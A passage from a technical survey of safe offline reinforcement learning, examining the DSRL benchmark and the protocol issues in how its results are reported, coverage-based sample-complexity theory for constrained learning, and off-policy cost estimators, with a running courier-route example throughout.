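Most of the scores quoted so far come from one public suite of tasks, but papers use it with different cost limits and different rules for choosing which results to report. Liu and colleagues released the suite in 2023 as three packages. FSRL trains policies in simulation and records their episodes, DSRL supplies the resulting datasets, and OSRL implements offline methods. The whole suite is usually called DSRL.

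### Tasks, data and scores

DSRL has 38 tasks in three simulators.

| Simulator | What the agent does | Tasks | Logged episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | Steers a point or car robot to goals, buttons or boxes, or in circles | 16 | 40,310 |
| SafetyGymnasium | Moves one of five robots forward under a speed limit | 5 | 11,399 |
| BulletSafetyGym | Runs or circles as a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot | 8 | 14,498 |
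| MetaDrive | Drives on easy, medium or hard roads in light, average or dense traffic | 9 | 9,000 |

For each task, Liu and colleagues trained online learners under a range of cost limits and recorded their episodes. They plotted the episodes by total reward and total cost and thinned the crowded regions to keep the data varied.

This kind of thinning can distort a log when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the courier firm kept at most 40 trips for each combination of reward and cost. It would keep all 8 incidents on route A but only 40 of the 792 clean trips, raising A's logged incident rate from 1% to 17%. B's would rise from 20% to 49%, and C's would stay at zero. Liu and colleagues describe the SafetyGymnasium tasks as highly random, so thinning may also have changed how often each outcome appears in those datasets.

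Users can make the datasets harder with three more filters. One removes episodes to make the data sparser. Another deletes a chosen range of rewards and costs to imitate a log from an overly cautious or overly risky operator. The third relabels a percentage of high-cost episodes with a low cost and a high reward. It comes closest to the problem of route C, where the log makes a dangerous choice look safe and profitable.

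The suite scores a policy by running it in the simulator. Normalised cost is the average episode cost divided by the limit, and a policy counts as safe if this is at most 1. Normalised reward is

(policy's reward − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward)

where the lowest and highest are fixed for each task and come from recorded episodes. The formula does not require the highest-reward episode to be safe, so a score of 1 may be out of reach for any policy within the limit. On the courier's log, always taking route C would score 1 for reward and 4 for cost. The best mix of A and B would score 0.32 and 1, and always taking A would score 0 and 0.1. A reward score of 0.3 can therefore be the best possible result.

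In the original protocol, researchers train each method under three cost limits with three random seeds, then run each policy for 20 episodes, for a total of 180 episodes per score. Averaging over limits can hide violations. If the limits were 10, 20 and 40, a policy with a cost of 15 under every limit would have normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, which is below 1, so the policy would count as safe even though it exceeds the limit of 10.

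### The first baselines

The next table shows the number of tasks on which each original baseline's average cost was within the limit. BC-All imitates the whole dataset.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium (21) | BulletSafetyGym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | All (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 17 | 6 | 8 | 31 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) | 9 | 5 | 7 | 21 |
| Constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ) | 7 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
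| BEAR-Lag | 4 | 1 | 9 | 14 |
| BCQ-Lag | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| COptiDICE | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| BC-All | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that CDT generally earned more reward than BC-Safe while staying safe, and did better on most tasks. Both methods stayed within the cost limit on 18 tasks, and CDT earned more reward on 15 of them. Only BC-Safe stayed within the limit on 13 other tasks, and only CDT did on three. If safety comes before reward, as Liu and colleagues recommend, CDT did better on 18 tasks and BC-Safe on 15, a much closer result than their summary suggests.

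CPQ and BEAR-Lag were safe on all nine driving tasks, but their average rewards were −0.06 and 0.02, about the same as the worst recorded episode. On the button tasks, CPQ earned high rewards, but its costs were 3 to 13 times the limit. Liu and colleagues attributed such swings between low rewards and unsafe behavior to inaccurate cost estimates.

Task design also affected the results. The two simulators have almost identical circling tasks, but CDT's cost for the circling car was 0.95 times the limit in BulletSafetyGym and 1.73 and 2.53 times the limit in the two SafetyGymnasium versions. Liu and colleagues think the longer episodes and shorter time steps in SafetyGymnasium may explain the difference.

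Most methods, especially BCQ-Lag and CPQ, became less safe as the filters removed data, while CDT changed little. Deleting the high-reward episodes from the lower-cost half of the data led to riskier behaviour on the BulletSafetyGym tasks. Deleting them from the higher-cost half tended to make the policies safer. When Liu and colleagues relabelled up to 10% of the data as lucky episodes, CPQ's reward fell sharply on SafetyGymnasium and its cost rose.

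### Reruns in 2025 and 2026

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares nine methods on all 38 tasks at a cost limit of 10. Its own method, QPT, stayed within the limit on all 38 tasks, BC-Safe on 37, FISOR on 33, CPQ on 27, CAPS on 25, CDT on 23, OASIS on 21, BCQ-Lag on 15 and COptiDICE on 14. Among the three safest methods, average reward was about 0.53 for QPT, 0.41 for BC-Safe and 0.38 for FISOR. CPQ's average was only 0.20, so many of its safe policies earned little reward.

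Brahmanage and Kumar use the original protocol with three cost limits. Their budget-based method, BCRL, stayed within the limit on all 28 tasks in their main table, compared with 25 for CAPS, 19 for CCAC, 16 for CDT and 11 for LSPC. BCRL earned a higher reward than CAPS on 19 of the 25 tasks where both stayed within the limit. LSPC earned a slightly higher reward than BCRL on the driving tasks (0.74 against 0.69), but its average cost there was 1.24 times the limit.

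Chemingui and colleagues set a stricter limit of 5 for the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. All four papers include these tasks, so comparing their results shows how much the protocol affects how many count as safe.

| Method | Liu and colleagues, three limits | Brahmanage and Kumar, three limits | *Q-learning Penalized Transformer*, limit 10 | Chemingui and colleagues, limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
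| BC-Safe | 6 | – | 8 | 1 |
| CDT | 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| CPQ | 4 | – | 8 | 5 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | – | 4 | 1 |
| CAPS | – | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| CCAC | – | 7 | – | 4 |
| FISOR | – | – | 8 | 6 |
| The paper's own method | – | 8 | 8 | 8 |

BC-Safe succeeds on nearly every task at a cost limit of 10 but fails seven of the eight at a limit of 5. A single ranking that combined the columns would therefore mostly reflect the different limits rather than the methods. CDT's two matching scores aren't independent evidence, because Brahmanage and Kumar reuse the CDT figures that Liu and colleagues published.

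Some figures in the QPT comparison also appear to come from the older study. The paper reports new runs of all the baselines at a limit of 10. But on the four button tasks, the rewards and costs for BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE match Liu and colleagues' averages over three limits to the last digit. BC-Safe's only failure, a cost of 3.38 times the limit on one circling task, also matches. Independent runs would be very unlikely to produce these 13 matches, so BC-Safe may have no failures at a limit of 10.

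Papers report different results for the same method even at the same cost limit. Chemingui and colleagues and the QPT paper both tested CAPS and FISOR on seven SafetyGymnasium tasks at a limit of 10. Of the 14 method-task pairs, three were safe in one paper and unsafe in the other. On the hopping robot, CAPS had a cost of 1.61 times the limit in one paper and 0.35 times the limit in the other. Zheng and colleagues found that FISOR met a limit of 5 on all eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, but Chemingui and colleagues found that it exceeded the same limit on two of them, with a cost of 2.52 times the limit for the running drone. A perfect safety score in a method's own paper is therefore weaker evidence than the same score in an independent test.

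### Choosing settings with the simulator

A true offline user has only the logged data. If researchers tune a method's settings by running its policies in the environment, the method benefits from information that the user would not have.

Liu and colleagues report tuning each method with a simulator. They first adjusted learning rates and network sizes until each learner could complete the task without a cost limit. Then they set a limit of 40, searched a grid of safety settings, and kept the combination that performed best in simulation. They wanted to measure what each method could achieve, and left tuning without a simulator outside the scope of the study. However, they reported the final version of each policy rather than the best one seen during training.

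The QPT paper went further and chose each method's reported configuration by its measured reward and cost. The reported costs show signs of this selection. CDT's cost is between 0.94 and 1.00 times the limit on ten tasks, and between 1.00 and 1.25 times the limit on none. In Liu and colleagues' results, CDT has four tasks in the first range and six in the second. Ten costs just under the limit and none slightly over it would be unusual without selection, but discarding the configurations that exceed the limit produces this pattern.

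Chemingui and colleagues object to a fixed penalty weight on cost because choosing the weight would typically require validation in the simulator. But they also ran policies to choose the maximum weight and the number of candidate weights for their own method. Brahmanage and Kumar follow the original training protocol. They use one version of their method for the driving tasks, which they treat as deterministic, and another for the rest. An offline user who knew something about how random the task is could make the same choice.

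Someone with only a fixed dataset could follow Zheng and colleagues, who used the same FISOR settings for every task and chose the method's hazard label without running a policy.

Simulator access would solve the courier firm's problem with route C. A benchmark researcher would run the all-C policy for 60 trips, see about 24 incidents, and try other settings until the method produced a policy that avoided C. The method would then get credit for this in its published score, although nothing in the firm's log shows that C is dangerous.

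Selecting policies by their measured cost also makes the reported costs too low. Suppose a researcher trains ten policies that each cause an average of 0.15 incidents per trip, against a limit of 0.10, and runs each for 60 trips. A policy passes if it has at most six incidents, which happens 18% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is 87%. Running the chosen policy on new trips would expose the error, but reporting its cost from the original 60 would not.

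### What an average leaves out

Most of these scores come from only three training runs per setting, and the runs can differ greatly. For three costs that cannot be negative, the standard deviation is at most √3, or about 1.73, times the mean, and it reaches this maximum only when two of the costs are zero. Chemingui and colleagues' results include four such cases. In one, CPQ on the circling ball had a mean of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 1.92, so two runs had no violations and the third had a cost of about 3.3 times the limit. Another is the O3SRL drone result described earlier, with one run at about twice the limit. Of these two results, only CPQ's counts as unsafe, but in both cases an operator who trained once would have had a one-in-three chance of getting an unsafe policy.

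Single episodes can also be much worse than the average, as with the courier firm's best mix, which meets the limit on average but exceeds it on one trip in ten. Similarly, BCRL's cost on one button task has a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 2.10. When costs cannot be negative, the largest must be at least the mean plus the variance divided by the mean, about 6.4 here. Brahmanage and Kumar don't say whether the spread is over episodes or training runs, but in either case at least one episode or run had a cost of more than five times its limit.

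Published spreads can also be hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues label theirs as the standard deviation over all 180 episodes, which would include differences between limits. But BEAR-Lag on the running ball has a cost of 5.03 with a spread of 0.00. A spread of zero across three limits would require the policy's cost to rise in exact proportion to the limit, so the calculation probably left out some of the variation.

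None of these comparisons reports the share of episodes that exceed the cost limit, so an operator who needs to cap that share, for example at 5% of trips, can't use them to choose a method.

### Simulated logs and real ones

The benchmark data comes from policies trained online under many cost limits, with full access to the simulator. Most datasets therefore contain episodes from a policy trained to meet a limit close to the test limit, which helps explain why BC-Safe does so well. A real log may come from a single operator who was never trying to meet the new limit, like the hurried driver in the earlier example. The filter that deletes high-reward, low-cost episodes reproduces part of this problem, but the main comparisons use the unfiltered data.

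The simulators also record a cost at every step, whereas a company may learn of an accident weeks later, never record a near miss, or fail to measure the conditions that made a trip dangerous. Liu and colleagues had used only three simulators, so in their 2023 preprint they asked other researchers to contribute "ideally real-world datasets".

The ship-navigation test by Brahmanage and Kumar uses records of real voyages through the Singapore Strait, a busy shipping lane. The table compares four learned policies with the recorded ships.

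| Policy | Share of successful voyages | Rate of close encounters | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded ships | 1.00 | 0.30 | 4.4 |
| BCRL | 0.88 | 0.26 | 3.7 |
| CAPS | 0.73 | 0.23 | 5.7 |
| LSPC | 0.23 | 0.17 | 8.5 |
| CCAC | 0.00 | 0.11 | 21.4 |

Policies that completed fewer voyages had fewer close encounters. CCAC had the lowest rate of close encounters, but it never completed a voyage and travelled at more than 40 knots, nearly five times the speed of the recorded ships. In the same paper, it stayed within the cost limit on seven of the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. Of the four policies, BCRL completed the most voyages and had the most close encounters, though fewer than the recorded ships. These results don't show which policy is safest for a ship that has to complete its voyage.

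Recorded traffic also makes collisions hard to measure. Other ships in the log changed course in response to the original ship. If a test replays their tracks, a new policy that cuts across a lane may meet a ship that does not avoid it, or pass safely through a gap that another captain opened for the original ship.

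## How much data, and of what kind, is enough

The benchmark logs may be a closer match than real logs to the policies that learners need to find. Theorists measure how well a log matches a policy and use that number to calculate how many logged steps a learner needs.

### The concentrability coefficient

The *concentrability coefficient* of a policy π is the largest weight needed to make the log match π:

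κ(π) = max over (s, a) of d(s, a) / d_D(s, a)

where d is the occupancy measure of π and d_D is the log's. Papers usually write C for this number, but here C already stands for cost. Besides the 2.43 for the courier's best A/B mix and the 200 for always taking C, κ is 1.25 for always taking route A and 5.1 for always taking B.

The coefficient converts an average error on the log into an average error under the policy. If g(s, a) is the size of a critic's error, then

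Σ d(s, a) g(s, a) = Σ d_D(s, a) · [d(s, a)/d_D(s, a)] · g(s, a) ≤ κ(π) · Σ d_D(s, a) g(s, a)

because no ratio in the brackets exceeds κ(π).

The firm's logged incident rates are right for A and B but 0.4 too low for C, which makes up 0.5% of the log, so the average error on the log is 0.002. For the mix, the inequality limits the error to 2.43 × 0.002, or about 0.005. For always taking C, the limit is 200 × 0.002 = 0.4, which equals the firm's actual error.

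In longer problems, the relevant error is the *Bellman error*, the gap between a critic's estimate and the immediate cost plus the discounted estimate for the next step, averaged over possible next states. An identity in Ko and colleagues' proofs implies that the error in a policy's estimated total cost is the Bellman error, averaged over the policy's own occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 2.43, an average Bellman error of 0.001 on the log can therefore produce an error of 0.24 in the estimated total cost.

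### Covering every policy or only one

Early theory assumed *full coverage*, meaning that a single number bounds κ(π) for every policy. For the courier that number is 200, because κ(π) is highest for the policy that always takes C. If the firm added a route that no van had taken, the number would be infinite. Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that most real applications violate this assumption, since the log would have to contain every possible state-action pair.

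*Partial coverage* requires only that the log cover one good policy. This is a much weaker requirement, because the courier's best mix has κ = 2.43 no matter how many untried routes exist. In the theorems below, the amount of data needed grows with κ², so lowering κ from 200 to 2.43 cuts that amount by a factor of about 6,800.

Pessimism makes the weaker assumption sufficient. Suppose that a learner's reward estimate for each policy π is within a margin m(π) of the truth, and that the margin is large for poorly covered policies. A learner that maximises the estimate may pick a policy π̂ whose estimate is inflated, and can guarantee only

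R(π̂) ≥ R(π*) − m(π*) − m(π̂)

where π* is the best policy. Nobody knows in advance which policy the learner will pick, so m(π̂) is small for certain only if every policy is well covered. A learner that maximises the estimate *minus* the margin gets

R(π̂) ≥ R(π*) − 2m(π*)

The margin of the chosen policy no longer appears. Ozdaglar and colleagues credit a series of papers from 2020 and 2021 with using this idea to replace the requirement of full coverage with coverage of a single optimal policy.

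The learner has to be pessimistic about each policy separately. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) contrasts this with a common alternative, in which the learner finds the plausible world with the lowest achievable reward and then uses the best policy for that world. Suppose that action x has a reward of 1 and action y a reward of 0 in one plausible world, and that their rewards are 0.49 and 0.51 in another. The best achievable reward is lower in the second world, so the alternative rule picks y, which gets no reward if the first world is real. A learner that compares the worst case of each action picks x, whose reward is at most 0.02 below the best in either world. An upper bound on each policy's own cost is this safer kind of pessimism.

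### What a constraint adds

A cost limit changes which policy the log has to cover, so a log that covers the best policy without a limit can be useless for learning one that meets the limit. Suppose A and B are the only routes and every logged trip went by B. Without a limit, the best policy is always to take B, and the log covers it perfectly, with κ = 1. Under the limit of 0.1, any permitted policy has to use A on most trips, so its κ is infinite.

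Full compliance with the limit is also harder to achieve than near-compliance. The best policy normally uses its whole allowance, so a pessimistic learner must choose a slightly safer one, such as a blend of the best policy and one whose cost is well below the limit. Slater's condition guarantees that this lower-cost policy exists, and its distance below the limit is the *Slater margin* φ, which is 0.09 for route A. If the firm holds back 0.03 of its allowance, B's share falls from 47% to 32% and the firm loses 0.32 in reward per trip, which is the amount held back multiplied by 10.5, the price per incident found earlier.

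The firm needs far more data when a route's true rate is close to the limit. With a limit of 0.015, route A complies, since its true rate is 0.01. But with 800 logged trips by A, its estimate plus two standard errors is 0.017, so the firm would have to reject it. About 1,600 trips would be enough to accept it. With a limit of 0.0125, the firm would need about 6,300, because halving the margin between the true rate and the limit quadruples the data needed.

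Theorems on how much data is enough come in two forms. The usual form guarantees that the learned policy's cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. A stronger form guarantees that the cost stays within the limit, but it requires data on both the best policy and a safer policy to mix with it. Both guarantees hold with a stated probability and apply only to the average cost.

### The main results

Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, study problems in which a list of d known features describes each state-action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. They phrase constraints as signals that must stay above a threshold, so a cost c between 0 and 1 becomes the signal 1 − c. They assume that the log covers an optimal policy with a known coefficient κ and that a known Slater margin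 φ exists. With probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm returns a policy whose average reward per step is within ε of the best and whose average cost per step is at most ε over the limit, if the number of logged steps is of order

κ² d³ log(…) / ((1 − γ)² φ² ε²)

The logarithm contains d, δ, φ, ε, γ, the number of actions and the number of steps itself.

ε can look stricter than it is when cost is averaged per step. With γ = 0.99, an excess of 0.01 per step adds up to an excess of 1 in total discounted cost. To keep the total excess to 0.1, a user would have to cut ε from 0.01 to 0.001, which takes 100 times as much data.

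The formula shows how the data requirement grows, but it is a poor guide to how much data is actually needed. For the courier, with one feature per route, γ = 0 and ε = 0.01, it gives about 200 million trips, leaving out the logarithm and an unstated constant. By counting incidents directly, the firm could estimate the cost of the mix to within 0.01, at two standard errors, from about 7,500 trips.

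Hong and Tewari improve on an earlier algorithm that handled only reward and needed data in proportion to 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error. Halving the error therefore took 16 times as much data instead of four times as much. The earlier algorithm ran one loop inside another and used fresh samples for each step. The new algorithm reuses the data by searching only combinations of logged feature vectors with coefficients no larger than κ.

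They also show how to meet the thresholds exactly. The user tightens each threshold by φε before running the algorithm, assuming that the log covers both the best policy and a safer one. Blending a share ε of the safer policy into the best one meets the tightened thresholds and lowers reward by at most ε. The algorithm must then be accurate to φε rather than ε, which by the formula above multiplies the data needed by 1/φ², or about 120 for the courier.

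Linear features can also make it possible to evaluate actions that the log doesn't contain. Hong and Tewari prove a version of their unconstrained result in which the log has to cover the policy's average features instead of its individual actions. If incident rates were the sum of a fixed amount per junction and a fixed amount per kilometre, the firm could estimate the rate of an untried route from its length and number of junctions. If the route also crossed a ford, the estimate would leave out any added risk, and the firm couldn't detect the error from the log.

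Ko and colleagues drop the linear structure and search finite sets of candidate weights, policies and critics. The sets must contain the weights of an optimal policy and the value functions of every candidate policy, which is a stronger requirement. The excess cost and the shortfall in reward are then of order κ√((log N)/n), where n is the number of logged steps and N combines the number of constraints with the sizes of the sets. This informal bound omits γ and φ, which presumably enter much as in the linear case, because the critics may take values as large as (2 + 1/φ)/(1 − γ).

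| Result | The log must cover | Other main assumptions | Logged steps for an error of ε, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | every policy the algorithm may try | critics can represent every regression target | proportional to 1/ε² |
| Hong and Tewari | one optimal policy | linear rewards and transitions; κ and φ known | κ²d³ / ((1 − γ)²φ²ε²), times a logarithm |
| Ko and colleagues, log's distribution known | one optimal policy | critics include every policy's value function; κ and φ known | κ²(2 + 1/φ)² log N / ((1 − γ)²ε²) |
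| Ko and colleagues, log's distribution unknown | one optimal policy | as above | κ² log N / ε², with γ and φ left out |

Le and colleagues' method sits in the first row because the player that sets its Lagrange multiplier needs an accurate cost estimate for each policy the other player proposes. Ko and colleagues explain that a pessimistic critic does not help, since overestimating the cost would push the multiplier too high and underestimating it would leave the multiplier too low. The data must therefore cover the intermediate policies well, not only the final one. Methods based on the linear programme avoid the problem because they search over weights on logged steps.

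Ko and colleagues list two other methods from 2024 as needing only partial coverage. A weighted actor-critic by Honghao Wei and co-authors needs either a reference policy or the distribution of the logged data, and it depends on a minimax problem that Ko and colleagues consider intractable. A primal-dual method by Haobo Zhang and co-authors needs the distribution of the logged data.

Every result in the table that gives an explicit rate under partial coverage assumes that logged steps are independent draws from one distribution. A log of 1,000 steps from a single drive contains much less information than 1,000 independent draws, because the road, the weather and the driver hardly change between steps.

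### How one of the proofs works

The proof for a known log distribution is short, and it shows where each assumption does its work. The learner plays a game on the logged data. One player chooses weights w, none larger than κ. The other chooses a function ν of the state and a price λ between 0 and B = 1 + 1/φ. With the quantity e = r − λc + γν(s′) − ν(s) from COptiDICE, the payoff is

L(w, ν, λ) = (1 − γ)ν(s₀) + E[w · e] + λ(1 − γ)b

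The weights player maximizes it and the other player minimizes it. Let r̄(π) and c̄(π) be the average reward and cost per step of policy π, so its excess cost is c̄(π) − (1 − γ)b.

The argument needs these facts:

- If w* are the weights of the best policy π*, the flow constraints cancel every term with ν in it. The payoff is r̄(π*) minus λ times the excess cost of π*. That excess is never positive, so the payoff is at least r̄(π*), whatever the other player does.
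- For any weights w, let π be the policy that they imply, and let ν be the value function of π for the reward r − λc. The Bellman equation then makes the payoff equal to r̄(π) minus λ times the excess cost of π.
- The payoff calculated from n logged steps is within some η of the true payoff, for all choices at once. Each step contributes at most about κ(1 + B)/(1 − γ), so η is of order κ(1 + B)/(1 − γ) × √(log N/n).

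Let ŵ be the weights that the learner ends up with and π̂ their policy. At the end of the game, w* would do no better than ŵ on the logged data, and no other choice of ν and λ would lower the payoff. Switching from the true payoff to the logged one and back costs 2η. Together, for any price λ up to B,

r̄(π*) ≤ r̄(π̂) − λ × (excess cost of π̂) + 2η

With λ = 0, this says that π̂ earns at least r̄(π*) − 2η.

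To bound the cost, set λ = B. If π̂ has an excess cost of v, then B·v ≤ r̄(π̂) − r̄(π*) + 2η. Ko and colleagues conclude that v is at most 4η/B, but that step needs an upper bound on r̄(π̂) − r̄(π*), and they have proved only a lower bound. A policy that breaks the limit may well earn more than π*. An argument they use elsewhere in the paper fills the gap. The optimal Lagrange multiplier is at most 1/φ, so breaking the limit by v can raise the reward by at most v/φ. Then B·v ≤ v/φ + 2η, and since B = 1/φ + 1, v is at most 2η.

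The repaired version also shows why the cap B must be at least the optimal Lagrange multiplier. If B were smaller, a policy could gain more reward by violating the constraint than it would lose in penalties. Coverage matters only through w* and the size of η, and the log never has to cover π̂ or any other policy the learner considered along the way. Because the log need not cover these policies and nobody knows in advance which one the learner will return, its function class must include the value function of every policy.

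### Two worlds with the same log

Some coverage is always necessary. Suppose the firm opens a route D, which earns 5 per trip and has no logged trips. D might never have an incident, or it might have one on every trip. A, B and C are the same in both cases, so any given set of logs is equally likely in both. Any learning method must therefore return the same policy, or the same probability distribution over policies if the method is randomized.

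A policy that stays within the limit in the dangerous world earns at most 1.95 per trip in either world, whereas always taking D would earn 5 in the harmless one. A policy that earns close to 5 in the harmless world causes an incident on nearly every trip in the dangerous one. Another million trips by A, B and C would not help choose between these policies, because none of them would test D.

Partial-coverage guarantees don't contradict this, because they apply in only one of the worlds. In the dangerous world, the best policy is the A/B mix, with κ = 2.43, and a pessimistic learner can approach it. In the harmless world, the best policy has infinite κ, so the theorems give no guarantee.

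The learner can do better only with an assumption that links D to the logged routes, such as the linear features above.

### When covering the best policy is not enough

Liu, Snyder and Wei prove that hidden actions can do harm even when the log covers the optimal policy well. They study problems without constraints and give the learner a short list of functions that includes the optimal value function Q*. They also assume *Bellman completeness*, meaning that applying a Bellman backup to any function on the list gives another function the learner can represent. These assumptions had seemed a plausible basis for learning from partial coverage.

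In this example, the learner first chooses action u or v. One earns 1 with probability ½ and the other with probability ½ + Δ. The better action leads through a large group of intermediate states to a final state where the logged action, z, earns 1. The worse action leads through a different group to a final state where z earns nothing, one of two unlogged actions earns 1, and the other earns −2. The log covers the best policy with κ of at most 2, and the list contains only four functions.

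A learner that reaches the wrong final state can only take z safely, so it must work out whether u or v leads to the right one. Telling the two payments apart takes about 1/Δ² samples. The other way is to see the same intermediate state twice, once just after the first choice and once just before the final state. If there are S states, this takes about √S samples. Liu, Snyder and Wei show that an average loss of at most ε requires a number of logged steps of order

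(1/ε) × min(√S, 1/Δ²)

With Δ = 0.01 and 100 million states, that is 10,000/ε, and it grows without limit as Δ shrinks and the number of states S grows. In simpler problems, confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ reduces the value by only Δ. Here the loss is about ½, because the wrong first choice leads to a state where the only good action has never been tried. Recording whole episodes instead of separate steps helps only up to a point, because it also fails on a longer version of the example.

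The result applies to constrained learning too, because any unconstrained problem can be written as a constrained one whose cost is always zero, so the constraint never binds. It doesn't contradict Ko and colleagues, who make the stronger assumption that the functions they consider include the value function of every policy, not just the optimal one, and the weights of an optimal policy.

Other assumptions can also give guarantees in the unconstrained case, but one of the most common, a *value gap* between the best and second-best action in each state, is poorly suited to constrained problems. Liu, Snyder and Wei obtain guarantees under this assumption. Under a similar one, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove an error bound of order 1/(gap × √n) without needing completeness. In the courier example, A and B have equal value at the Lagrange multiplier that solves the constrained problem, so the gap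 is zero and the bound is infinite. The same tie occurs in any constrained problem whose best policy has to randomise.

### Can a user check coverage?

With one state and three routes, the firm can calculate κ for any policy by dividing the policy's route shares by the logged ones. But the theorems use κ for the best policy, and the best policy depends on incident rates that the firm doesn't know. Route C's five clean trips could have happened with a true incident rate of 0.40 or 0.05. If the rate is 0.40, the best policy has a κ of 2.43, but if it is 0.05, the best policy always takes C and has a κ of 200. The firm therefore can't tell from the log whether it has good coverage.

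Hong and Tewari assume that the learner knows a bound on this κ and uses it to cap the weights, as do Ko and colleagues. The table shows what the firm would do under different caps if it trusted the logged rates.

| Cap on weights | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | True incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.09 |
| 2.43 | 51% | 47% | 1% | 0.105 |
| 20 | 42% | 48% | 10% | 0.14 |
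| 200 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

With the right cap, the learned policy nearly satisfies the limit. With a cap that is too low, it gives up a little reward. A generous cap allows C again, though it might look like the careful choice to a firm unsure of κ.

In longer problems, even a single policy's κ is hard to calculate, because it depends on how often the new policy reaches each state. If a policy steers a robot into a corridor that the log never shows, the weights on the logged steps can't reveal it. For individual decisions, the firm can get a partial warning if it knows the probability with which the behaviour policy chose each action. If a new policy sends 20% of vans by the unlogged route D, the weights on the logged trips average about 0.8 instead of 1, and the missing 0.2 is the share of the new policy's trips for which the log has no evidence.

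## Estimating a policy's cost without running it

The weights on logged trips also let the firm estimate what a new policy will cost. For the best mix of A and B, the weighted incidents average 0.100 per trip, exactly the limit. This is a *point estimate*, a single best guess that doesn't account for chance variation in the log. A *confidence bound*, like the 95% upper bounds on each route's incident rate, accounts for that variation and holds in at least 95% of the logs that the same dispatching could have produced. This guarantee applies only to a policy that the firm chose before looking at the log. If the firm searched the log for a good policy first, it needs a bound that holds for whichever policy the search returns. It can get one by using a wider margin or by computing the bound on data that the search did not use.

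### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates the new policy's cost by averaging, over the logged episodes,

(total cost) × [π(a₁|s₁)/π_β(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂)/π_β(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T)/π_β(a_T|s_T)]

where π is the new policy and π_β the behaviour policy. Each ratio compares how often the two policies would take the logged action. The transition probabilities cancel because both policies face the same environment, so the method needs neither a model nor a critic. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning that they would average out to the true cost over many possible logs, provided that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the new policy takes.

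The method needs the probability with which the behaviour policy chose each logged action. A firm that never recorded these probabilities has to estimate them, and the errors multiply across the steps of an episode. If the ratios are 5% too high at every step, the weight of a 100-step episode is 131 times too large.

Even with exact ratios, estimates can be unreliable when episodes are long. Suppose an episode is a day of 20 deliveries, and the firm wants to evaluate the A/B mix. A day with 16 trips by A and 4 by B, the log's usual proportions, gets a weight of about 0.04. A day with 20 trips by B gets a weight of 51 million, and any day with a trip by C gets zero. The weights should average 1, but with 1,000 logged days the standard error of that average is 1.8, compared with 0.02 when each episode is one delivery. The variance grows exponentially with the length of the episode. *Reliable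 Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) uses the established name for this problem, the "curse of horizon".

*Per-decision* importance sampling reduces the variance by multiplying the cost at each step only by the ratios up to that step. An incident on the day's first delivery then has a weight of at most 2.43, whatever the driver did afterwards. Incidents late in the day are still weighted by nearly the full product of ratios.

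*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This keeps the estimate within the range of the logged costs but biases it. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) explain in *Bootstrapping with Models* that with one logged episode the method estimates the behaviour policy's value, and that the estimate moves towards the new policy's value as data accumulates. If the log is safer than the new policy, as it is for the A/B mix, a small sample therefore makes the new policy look too safe.

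### Using a critic

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a cost critic for one fixed policy, without using action probabilities or multiplying ratios. It also takes no minimum over actions, so it avoids one source of underestimated cost. But if the policy came from a critic that underestimated the cost of an unfamiliar action, an FQE critic trained on the same log can easily make the same mistake.

FQE also depends on a function class, such as a network architecture, that can represent every regression target. Le and colleagues prove an error bound for FQE that includes the *inherent Bellman error*, the worst misfit between a target and the closest function in the class. This error doesn't shrink as the log grows, and they say that estimating it is generally impossible. In the bound, it counts twice as much as a regression error of the same size.

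A *doubly robust* estimator uses a critic and corrects it with importance weights. It works backwards through each episode:

V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t [c_t + γV_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

Here V̂ and Q̂ are the critic's forecasts for the new policy, and ρ_t is the ratio for step t. If the critic is accurate, the bracket averages zero and the weights magnify less noise. If the critic is wrong but the ratios are right, the correction removes the critic's error on average. Jiang and Li extended this estimator from one-step problems to longer episodes in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Thomas and Brunskill extended it further in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and report that the mean squared error of their estimates was often orders of magnitude lower than that of existing methods.

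The correction helps only on average. If a road engineer who knows that route C is dangerous forecasts 0.3 incidents per trip, the five clean trips, each with a weight of 200, add a correction of 5 × 200 × (0 − 0.3)/1,000 = −0.3. The doubly robust estimate for always taking C is therefore 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, the same as it would be without the engineer's forecast.

| Estimator | What it needs | Bias | Variance |
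|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Probabilities of the logged actions | None if the log covers the new policy's actions | Can grow exponentially with episode length |
| Per-decision | The same | The same | Lower, but still grows |
| Weighted | The same | Towards the log's own cost; fades with more data | Lower |
| Doubly robust | Probabilities and a critic | None if the probabilities are right and the log covers the policy | Low if the critic is good |
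| FQE | A function class that fits every target | Remains if the class is wrong | Usually low |

### Bounds for the three routes

*Hoeffding's inequality* turns an importance-sampling estimate into a confidence bound. If no trip costs more than 1 and no weight exceeds w_max, the true cost is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(estimated cost) + w_max × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

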